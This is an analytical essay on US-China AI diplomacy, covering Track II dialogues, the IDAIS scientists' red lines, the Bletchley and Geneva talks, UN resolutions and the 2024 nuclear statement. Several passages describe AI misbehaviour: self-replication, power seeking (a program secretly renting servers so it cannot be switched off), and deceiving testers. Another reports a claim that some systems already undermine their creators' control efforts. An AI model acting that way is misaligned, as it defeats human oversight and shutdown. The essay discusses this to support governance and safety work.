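Since 2024 the Brookings-Tsinghua teams have spent more time on advanced AI in general. In Venice in October 2024 they discussed catastrophic risks and disinformation (CISS, 2024). In February 2025 they proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each team defined nine of them (CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025). The thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, included two exercises, one on threats from non-state actors and one on AI systems that behave inconsistently (CISS, report on the thirteenth round, 2025). The fourteenth round, in Munich, had over 40 participants (CISS, 2026) and covered how to keep AI systems aligned with human aims and prevent a loss of control. In June 2026 the teams also held a smaller meeting in Geneva, between rounds.

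This brings the talks closer to AI accidents, and Lu thought safety was a more promising subject than how states behave. Lu said governments had spent years on norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace that nobody could easily verify, then accused each other of breaking them. Safety is more technical, and neither country wants an AI system to get out of control.

The teams still had different expectations. Hass had the impression that Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about AGI, and in January 2025 Lu doubted that the current technical path would lead to it. Xiao replied that Chinese experts disagreed fiercely among themselves about this. The American definition of a catastrophic risk also has a very high threshold, such as permanent harm to a fifth of a country's people or the loss of half its infrastructure, so faulty code that blacked out one city would fall far short of it.

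Members of both teams tried to connect accidents with military crises in a joint paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In it, Sisson divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can start with a government's use of AI or with a technical failure, such as an error in the model or a signal distorted by natural conditions. If the injured country responds with its own AI systems, those systems could fail too. Sisson suggests that the two countries first decide which dangers to prioritise, based on their likelihood and severity, the number of foreseeable scenarios, or how soon the technology will be ready.

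In a contribution to Sisson's paper, Kahl turned this into practical steps. The two countries could agree on categories of incidents, announce military exercises that involve AI, and set standard procedures for communicating when an AI system has unintended effects. Kahl doubted that they could easily verify limits on deployment, partly because a thorough enough inspection might expose military secrets.

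### Evidence of influence on governments

The organisers' best example of success is Biden and Xi's nuclear statement of November 2024. In January 2025 Kahl proudly pointed out that the presidents had endorsed a principle the Track II teams agreed on. Forrest went further and appeared to credit the glossary for the progress.

The published record supports Kahl's more careful version. Brookings listed the nuclear principle among the teams' understandings in April 2024, seven months before the presidents affirmed it. The talks could therefore have influenced the presidents, but each government already had its own reasons to favour the principle. Forrest's explanation fits the dates less well, because the teams had agreed on the principle before they published any glossary.

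The governments reached the other two understandings before the experts did. In UN talks in 2019, China, the United States and 96 other countries accepted that humans must remain responsible for autonomous weapons and that international law applies to these weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US see risks AI systems can bring*. The experts could explore what these principles meant in practice.

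The official talks of May 2024 reflect less well on the dialogue. A month earlier, Brookings had written that the experts worked discreetly partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing directly with each other. The unofficial discussions had by then gone on for nearly five years, but Hass, in Brookings' 2026 podcast, called the official meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

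There is better evidence that participants had access to officials. Those in the Thailand dialogue met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that without Track II talks, AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the November 2023 summit between Biden and Xi. That may be right, but the participant was anonymous and had an obvious interest in crediting the talks.

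On the Chinese side, CISS (2026) reports that Xiao explained China's understanding of military AI terms at UN consultations in Geneva in June 2026, and that China's disarmament ambassador briefed the CISS delegation on official positions. The work on definitions thus reached government representatives. But Xiao drew on existing Chinese policy, and the ambassador was informing the scholars, so neither event shows that the talks changed any government's position.

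Founders Pledge's *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy*, a study for philanthropists, suggests that unofficial talks have less visible benefits. They can train experts whom governments may later need, and can keep a channel open when official diplomacy breaks down. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks clearly kept a channel open, since they started before the governments had an AI dialogue and continued after it stopped.

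### The sceptics' case and the replies

Critics can point first to the talks' lack of technical expertise, which is plain from the Chinese team list. Sun Chenghao, a member of that team, has also argued in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun 2024) for wider participation in AI talks. The organisers have since given people like Sellitto and Hamilton prominent roles. Official talks do not necessarily have more technical expertise. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans sent technical experts to official talks in 2024, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts.

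A second complaint is that the participants can't commit anyone to anything. Xiao accepts this but sees it as a reason to hold the talks, because scholars can research a subject before governments are ready to discuss it. For example, scholars could start to define the strategic systems besides nuclear weapons that should stay under human control, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

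The Chinese participants' closeness to the state is harder to dismiss. The retired colonels, unnamed colleagues and briefings from an ambassador may reasonably make an American wonder whether the Chinese experts are giving their own opinions or official ones. The anonymous American in the Thailand dialogue assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information, and didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report was a fast way to send it. This works as long as the Americans are careful about what else they disclose. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that experts who discuss AI risks may also spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal what their country can do. Comparing published definitions carries little of that risk, but discussing how weapons fail could carry more.

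The organisers don't fully agree about trust either. Xiao believes the talks built real trust among the experts, but admits that rivalry limited their progress and that new sanctions made meetings harder. In the joint paper, Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust between the two countries "the only viable path forward". Edelman bases the dialogue on mutual interest instead. Edelman's view seems safer, because the meetings continued while trust between the governments declined. The personal trust Xiao describes is real, but it is limited to a few dozen people, and few of them would be on duty if an AI weapon misfired.

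## Meetings of scientists and companies since 2023

The Brookings-Tsinghua experts started with weapons and later turned to frontier models. From 2023, other groups met to discuss those models from the start. They included leading computer scientists and staff from AI companies, who had mostly been absent from the security dialogues. At first, these groups mainly feared an extreme kind of AI accident, in which developers lose control of a system that can outwit them.

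### The company meetings in Geneva

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's retelling of the story, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation experienced in conflict diplomacy, brokered the talks, according to DailyAI.

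The participants discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research. They hoped eventually to find a scientific way to build more sophisticated systems safely. One person who knew about the talks told the Financial Times that international safety standards would be impossible unless this group agreed on them, and that others would be easier to persuade if it did.

ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but sent nobody. The Western companies were therefore talking to Chinese scholars rather than their main Chinese competitors. One negotiator said the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand. There is no published text, so it is hard to say what the meetings achieved.

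### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known public series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists started it: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now also at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. At each meeting, the participants draft a joint statement and sign it under their own names.

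The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* dates it to 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. The 19 signatories called for coordinated research and regulation to prevent "unacceptable risks to humanity". Four of them worked at institutions in mainland China, including Zeng Yi, who drafted the Beijing AI Principles. None listed an AI developer, such as OpenAI or Baidu, as their current employer.

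The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, attracted Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and several senior people from Chinese technology companies, including Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. No American AI developer was among the signatories. The group proposed a set of red lines, a term World Economic Forum (2025) uses for specific boundaries that AI systems must not cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

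- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** An AI system must not be able to copy itself, or build an equally capable or stronger system, unless people explicitly approve and help. Engineers could still use AI to design its successor if they stayed in charge of the work.
- **Power seeking:** A system must not act to gain undue power or influence. A trading program that secretly rented extra servers so that nobody could switch it off would break this rule.
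- **Weapons:** A system must not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** A system must not be able to carry out, on its own, an attack that causes serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- **Deception:** A system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

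The rule on deception is needed to enforce the other four, because a safety test is useless if the model can hide what it can do. The rules on weapons and cyberattacks deal largely with misuse, and the rest with loss of control. Several of the rules are very strict because they forbid an ability and not just an action. A company could break the rule on cyberattacks by training a model capable of them, even if the model were never used outside the company. But words like "substantially" and "serious" are vague enough that people could often disagree about whether a rule has been broken.

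On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a co-organiser's account. It reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this did not commit them to anything.

### From red lines to release rules

In Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the scientists discussed how to enforce the lines. They wanted developers to prove to their national authorities that a system would not cross them. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes how the authorities of different countries would meet and agree to register models and disclose information about them. An international body would coordinate this work and could later set standards for verification. Under IDAIS's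 *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

The last idea is the weakest in the plan because the United States and China already restrict each other's trade for strategic reasons, and Beijing would have trouble telling a safety penalty from another attempt to hold back its companies. Still, the Venice signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist, so the demand for outside checks had some support inside companies in both countries.

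By its fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the group believed it had evidence of the deception it had warned about. The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring before and after a model's release, and they now wanted the red lines to be verifiable. Bowman signed again. Other signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun and the head of the AI institute at CAICT, the government think tank.

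The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders among the signatories. This meeting was about the misuse of AI. The signatories predicted that within a year terrorists, criminals and even lone individuals would gain some of the hacking abilities of states, and said that the US and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

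The scientists' demands were also more practical. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests before a model's release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted these rules set "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A delay would give defenders time to repair the flaws a model had found. A delay matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall them. The scientists also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

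The London statement doesn't mention red lines. The scientists now wanted to test for the abilities they had wanted to forbid in Beijing, and to control who got access to them. AI's progress may explain the change. The scientists wrote that by 2026 frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. Along with the evidence of deception from Shanghai, this put AI close to three of the five red lines, and arguably past some of them, though the group didn't declare that anyone had crossed one.

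The change may also have had political reasons. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on a conference in Shanghai that July, judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to persuade Chinese regulators and that joint action against misuse was more likely to succeed. The scientists mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

Wording remains a problem even among people who know each other well. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in both languages, and the two versions define "non-state actors" differently. The English version covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese version covers those who act without a government's authorisation. The two governments would be likely to argue about a case such as a private hacking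 firm working on a ministry's orders, which could fit the first definition but not the second.

### How many dialogues there are

In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review also gives a total of a dozen since 2023, but that total includes Track 1.5 talks.

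The figure of 12 almost certainly refers to separate dialogues, not individual meetings, because the five IDAIS meetings, the two company meetings in Geneva and six Brookings-Tsinghua rounds since February 2024 already add up to 13. Some of the 12 may be between Chinese and Europeans rather than Americans, since "the West" includes Europe. The count is useful as a sign of activity, but a dialogue that met once counts the same as one that has met 14 times.

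China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration even as policy cooperation broke down. The number of dialogues fits that argument, although it is easier to hold more meetings than to produce more results.

### The digital economy consensus of October 2025

Some dialogues covered AI among other subjects. The National Committee on US-China Relations and the China-US Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy talks in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Former officials, scholars and industry experts discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks, and wrote down what they agreed on. Trump and Xi met in South Korea while the talks were under way.

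In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the American and Chinese participants acknowledged that they use the word "safety" differently. The broad Chinese term *anquan* does not match American usage, in which "AI security" tends to refer to weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. The participants therefore thought "interoperable" test methods were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. Each country could keep its own rules as long as its testers could understand and use the other's results.

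They recommended that the two governments:

- agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure;
- begin talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing methods;
- support red lines for AI at the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks;
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading AI laboratories and safety experts, "not subject to bilateral pressures".

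The last recommendation would fill a gap in the Geneva meetings, which the big Chinese companies did not attend. It is also the hardest to imagine in practice, since a government can always forbid its laboratories to take part. Under the promise not to attack data centres, a victim would still have to prove who attacked it, but at least the ban would not depend on the attacker's motive. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, and that the deal was short-lived because neither trusted the other to judge intent.

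The participants called rebuilding trust "the primary prerequisite" for ending the uncertainty between the two countries, but most of their AI proposals, such as comparing test methods, do not require much trust.

### Benefits and dangers of the meetings

On the day of the first IDAIS statement, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). The guide focuses on unofficial meetings of mostly technical experts about AI systems that escape human control. Fynn Heide also signed the Ditchley Park statement and went on to run the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

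They expected two main benefits. Meetings could spread concern and understanding among people who make decisions about AI, and could prepare for deeper cooperation, as networks of experts seem to have done for nuclear arms control. A published statement could also weaken companies' belief that the other side will ignore safety, as Meserole thought the early Brookings-Tsinghua memos did for armed forces. Companies would presumably still want to see how their rivals act, as well as what their rivals' scientists sign.

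Guest and colleagues also warned of three ways in which a meeting could do harm, and proposed safeguards.

First, talking about powerful AI can make people want it. After hearing for two days how much such a system could do, a participant may be more interested in building one than in controlling it. The guide advises facilitators to keep to safety and avoid military applications, which encourage people to think about winning. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks did discuss military applications, so the advice suits meetings about accidents better than some other dialogues.

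Participants can also lose credibility at home. Outsiders may accuse them of helping an adversary, and officials may resent what looks like private foreign policy. The guide suggests reminding critics that rivals have often cooperated to reduce risks, and inviting people from other countries so the meeting looks less like a US-China affair. It also recommends neutral funding and confidentiality about who said what. Organisers may also keep the participant list private, but a statement without names carries less weight. IDAIS published the names of its signatories.

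Kimmel found another credibility problem in a small poll of seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work. They rated 12 topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue, while the other group was more hopeful about nearly all 12. With only 13 respondents, drawn from one diplomat's contacts and referrals, the poll is weak evidence, but the former officials had seen more negotiations fail.

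The third danger is that experts may give away knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. Companies will not send staff to meetings if they fear this. A leak could also speed up development and spread the knowledge to more reckless developers. Guest and colleagues recommend setting rules against sharing technical specifics, choosing participants who will respect those rules, and focusing on concepts.

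This safeguard of keeping to concepts will be harder to maintain as the meetings become more useful to engineers. "Do not let a model deceive its testers" is safe to discuss in general terms, but finding out whether a test catches deception requires looking at how the test works and what the model did.

### What the signed statements changed

The clearest changes are in who has influence in China. Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan all signed IDAIS statements and became leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment describes the association as the result of years of work by well-connected experts who took part in the international debate on frontier risks while responding to priorities at home. IDAIS was one part of that debate, and all three had excellent connections before they signed its statements.

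Similar worries appear in Chinese official texts. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, on a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", the subject of the first Beijing red line. The chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, reproduced in ifeng's *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026), said that AI must always remain under human control and that leading companies should fit their models with guardrails. It included no red lines or system of verification.

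*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), goes further and says that the IDAIS statements informed later official negotiations. That may be true of some talks, but it is unlikely for the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed only a day after the first statement appeared.

The idea of red lines has spread. In September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) at the United Nations, a campaign that demands an international agreement. Scientists have also kept working together. Concordia AI, the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies) and founders of IDAIS helped steer *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) from the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

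Company practice has changed less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models, including Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the red lines two months earlier. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise. Chinese companies also made safety commitments at home, but DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, did not join the second round.

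Shanghai AI Lab is a better example. In July 2025, the month it co-hosted IDAIS, it published the results of risk tests and a plan for managing frontier risks, which it prepared with Concordia AI. But the lab is state-backed, so it faces different pressures from a company that has to sell its models.

Neither government has accepted limits on development. After Trump and Xi's summit in September 2026, Lee (2026) noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that they had not agreed to slow anything down. China's foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The American policy closest to the London demands is the June 2026 executive order on testing models before release, but the testing is voluntary, and the scientists had asked for it to be required by law. The most prominent delay so far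 is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public, which it made before the scientists met, so their meeting did not cause it.

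## The government talks in Geneva and the nuclear agreement of 2024

The day after the scientists at Ditchley Park signed their first statement, the American and Chinese governments signed one of their own at a summit nearby. Over the following year, the two governments held a day of official talks on AI, backed each other's resolutions at the United Nations and agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons.

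### Bletchley

China nearly missed the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) recounts that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited Beijing over the objections of his predecessor Liz Truss, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include every leading AI power. But Sunak's deputy, Oliver Dowden, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries, Fortune (2023) reported. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, still attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

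On the first day Wu shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary. Raimondo said that countries could compete hard and still look for "global solutions to global problems". Wu called for joint work on the unintended harms of frontier models and said that all nations had a right to develop and use AI. Raimondo's department had tightened its limits on sales of AI chips to China two weeks earlier, and Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took Wu's remark about rights as a reference to the chips.

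Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The signatories distinguished "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control" (roughly, AI accidents) and accepted that either could do catastrophic harm. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write safety policies at home, "recognising our approaches may differ". No government promised to test a model, disclose a result or warn another government of anything, so neither the US nor China had to change a policy to sign.

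Experts drew opposite lessons from the event. Drexel told Henshall that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI, and that anyone who saw the two countries coming together was missing the overall picture. Robert Trager of Oxford pointed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which Washington and Moscow worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons despite terrible relations. The treaty shows that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other, but it mainly restrained other countries and let the two superpowers keep their arsenals. An effective AI safety agreement would have to restrain the United States and China themselves.

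### The promise at Woodside

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced systems "through U.S.-China government talks". In *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported an agreement to establish such talks. The Carnegie Endowment called this a "modest deliverable" because the two sides had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. It also found the official Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

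The same summit revived military contacts and set up a working group on illegal drugs. Military officers had existing meetings to return to and drug officials had a standing group to run, and a year later the two presidents could list several rounds of contact. The AI talks had only the summit's sentence on AI to build on. Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed to hold a first meeting only in April 2024, when they met in Beijing, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

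### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The United States sent a delegation led by Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. It included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to the ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. His colleagues came from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

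Technology specialists led the American delegation, while Yang, a specialist on America, led the Chinese one. The Chinese team included ministries that deal with AI, but the choice of Yang suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with the United States.

The governments had also announced different agendas. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reports that American officials wanted to discuss "risk and safety", especially in advanced systems, and expected no results beyond an exchange of views. They ruled out joint research and said their "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's list of topics, which were the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last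 item was broad enough to include chips, which the Americans had excluded.

The two sides met for a day and issued no joint statement, but each published its own account on the 15th. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). It gave no examples. The Chinese account, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), also describes a constructive exchange and records China's "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". Geopolitechs translated the same passage slightly more mildly, as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure". Both governments said they had discussed the risks of AI, but neither named any kind of accident.

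Hass called the meeting "shambolic", which is harsh for a first session that was never meant to produce a result. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that mid-level officials had met with low expectations, but still considered the meeting an important precedent. It suggested human control over nuclear weapons as the subject for the next talks.

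### Why the two sides talked past each other

Chinese officials saw safety and trade as one subject, and in a way the Americans did too, although the Americans might appear to have come to discuss safety and the Chinese to complain about trade.

Before the meeting, a US official told reporters that China's rapid use of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. On that view, limiting the chips China can buy is a way to reduce the danger. Bargaining over those limits in a meeting about safety would make no sense, because Washington would be giving up one protection to discuss another.

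Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, argued the opposite that July about a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese technology. He said such measures would not help AI develop healthily and would divide the world over technical standards and the rules for AI (quoted in Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). On this view, the restrictions are themselves a problem of AI governance, and a Chinese official who accepted American safety rules without mentioning the restrictions would be letting a rival decide both who gets the technology and how everyone must use it.

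The two governments also disagreed about where countries should write the rules for AI. In Geneva, China wanted the UN to be the "main channel", while the American account of the talks did not mention the UN. Two researchers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, think China probably prefers the UN because it wants to stop the United States from controlling global safety standards (Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The suspicion has some basis, but the Americans were hardly neutral either. They did much of their work on AI rules in the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China, and one American official said before the Geneva talks that the United States was in a competition "to shape the rules of the road".

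### Each other's resolutions at the United Nations

The two countries had more success at the UN, where each backed the other's resolution. The General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on 21 March 2024 and a Chinese-led one on 1 July, both without a vote. China was not among the first 55 sponsors of the American draft, but it was one of the 123 co-sponsors by the time the resolution was adopted. More than 140 countries sponsored the Chinese resolution, including the United States.

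The American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), deals with safeguards and with access for poorer countries. One clause in the draft encourages countries to let users and outsiders report technical flaws, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents" after a system is in use. The clause covers each country's own arrangements and does not require governments to tell each other what is reported. China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about helping developing countries to build and use AI.

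Neither resolution is binding, and both deal only with civilian AI, so the armed forces of both countries could ignore them. The American draft recommends transferring technology to developing countries "on mutually agreed terms", which lets any owner of the technology refuse. Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and part of a tug of war over AI. Lederer saw the two votes as cooperation. Both descriptions fit, since the countries were competing to be seen as leaders, and supporting each other's text was the easiest way to avoid looking obstructive.

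The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution, which calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day it passed, Fu thanked the United States for its positive role, then said that planned US investment limits did not foster such an environment.

### What the nuclear statement covers

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, for the last time during Biden's presidency, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". There was still no joint document, but this time the same phrase appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

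The sentence doesn't mention AI, though in both accounts it appears in a passage about AI. It says that humans must control one step, the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It doesn't define control, name the people who must exercise it or create any procedure.

Much can go wrong before that step. Suppose a satellite detects a flash of heat over the Pacific. An AI early-warning system identifies it as a missile, another system predicts that it will hit a submarine base, and a decision-support system ranks a nuclear strike first among the possible responses. The president has a few minutes to decide and approves the strike. The country has kept its commitment because a human controlled the decision, although software supplied all the information behind it. If the flash was sunlight on a cloud, the early-warning and decision-support systems caused an AI accident that the Lima statement does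 nothing to prevent.

The agreement also leaves out conventional weapons. An AI-guided missile with a conventional warhead could hit a radar station or command post that a country's nuclear forces depend on, and start a nuclear crisis without anyone deciding to use a nuclear weapon. The presidents addressed such weapons only in the next sentence of their statement, a vague call for a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI.

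### Why it was cheap and why nobody can check it

The United States gave up nothing new in Lima. It had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, during a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Camp and Bachman point out. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also told reporters that he saw no "imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)). Leaders also have a selfish reason to avoid it, because a machine that can launch without permission takes the country's most important decision away from them.

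China moved somewhat further than the United States. It had declined to sign an American declaration on military AI in November 2023, and a reporter reminded Sullivan that it had also not joined a text on AI and nuclear launches from a conference in Seoul earlier in 2024. Asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and there was one now. Camp and Bachman think that China may have refused the 2023 declaration to keep its military options open. If so, it probably helped that the Lima statement was narrow and ruled out only an option that China had little reason to want.

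Neither government can verify that the other is keeping the promise. An inspector who understood the software for nuclear orders well enough to check it would also learn how to attack it, and the inspection would be out of date after the next update. A deeper difficulty is that human control depends partly on how people behave under pressure. An officer who has four minutes and has never seen the computer make a mistake may approve whatever it recommends, and on paper that command system would look the same as one in which the officer thinks for himself.

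Verification matters less for a promise that both sides want to keep anyway. But if one side changed its mind, perhaps because it feared a first strike that could kill its leaders before they gave an order, the other would have no reliable way to find out.

### Symbol or precedent

There is a strong case for calling the statement symbolic. The two governments promised not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, which neither was about to do, and they set out no means of checking and no timetable for further work. *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, from VOV World, part of Vietnam's state broadcaster, said it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow, but noted that the statement was the first step of its kind between the two countries.

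Sullivan accepted much of this. "You need to start somewhere," he said, with basic principles, and build from there. He thought the larger danger would come in the long term, if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He distinguished arms control, which covers how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from nuclear risk reduction, which covers practices that help countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation. The Lima statement was meant as a start on risk reduction, and he did not predict that China would take another step. Five months later, Camp and Bachman called the statement a "significant breakthrough" and thought it showed that China would rule out some military uses of AI.

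For two years the critics had the stronger argument, since the governments announced nothing that built on the statement. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 has strengthened Sullivan's case. It covers more than nuclear weapons, and a different American president reached it. That doesn't prove that the Lima statement led to it, but it suggests that the two countries could return to a narrow promise about human control after a long silence. The 2024 statement still offers very little protection against accidents.

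### Why the talks stopped

Neither government seems to have announced an end to the Geneva talks or given a reason for ending them. Officials' statements at the time suggest several causes, including the change of American president in January 2025. But Biden still had eight months in office after Geneva, enough time for a second session.

The first meeting in Geneva had not made a second likely, and neither side's account mentions a date for one. The Americans had wanted to exchange views and had done so, while the Chinese had wanted the restrictions eased and had heard before they arrived that they would not be. Three weeks later, Xu and Sun warned that rivalry and a lack of trust could slow cooperation, and that diplomacy might not keep up with the technology. Senior officials remained in contact. Sullivan discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in August 2024, and officials negotiated the Lima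 wording. But these contacts involved only a few people, and the technical ministries that had gone to Geneva apparently had no further meetings.

In Lima the two sides did not resolve the main obstacle, American limits on technology. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said that "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict limits on a small range of technology, was not how a major country should behave. Sullivan told the press in response that the limits affected a very small part of trade with China, and that his team would urge its successors to keep them. Biden also raised Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, and Xi answered that there was no evidence for them.

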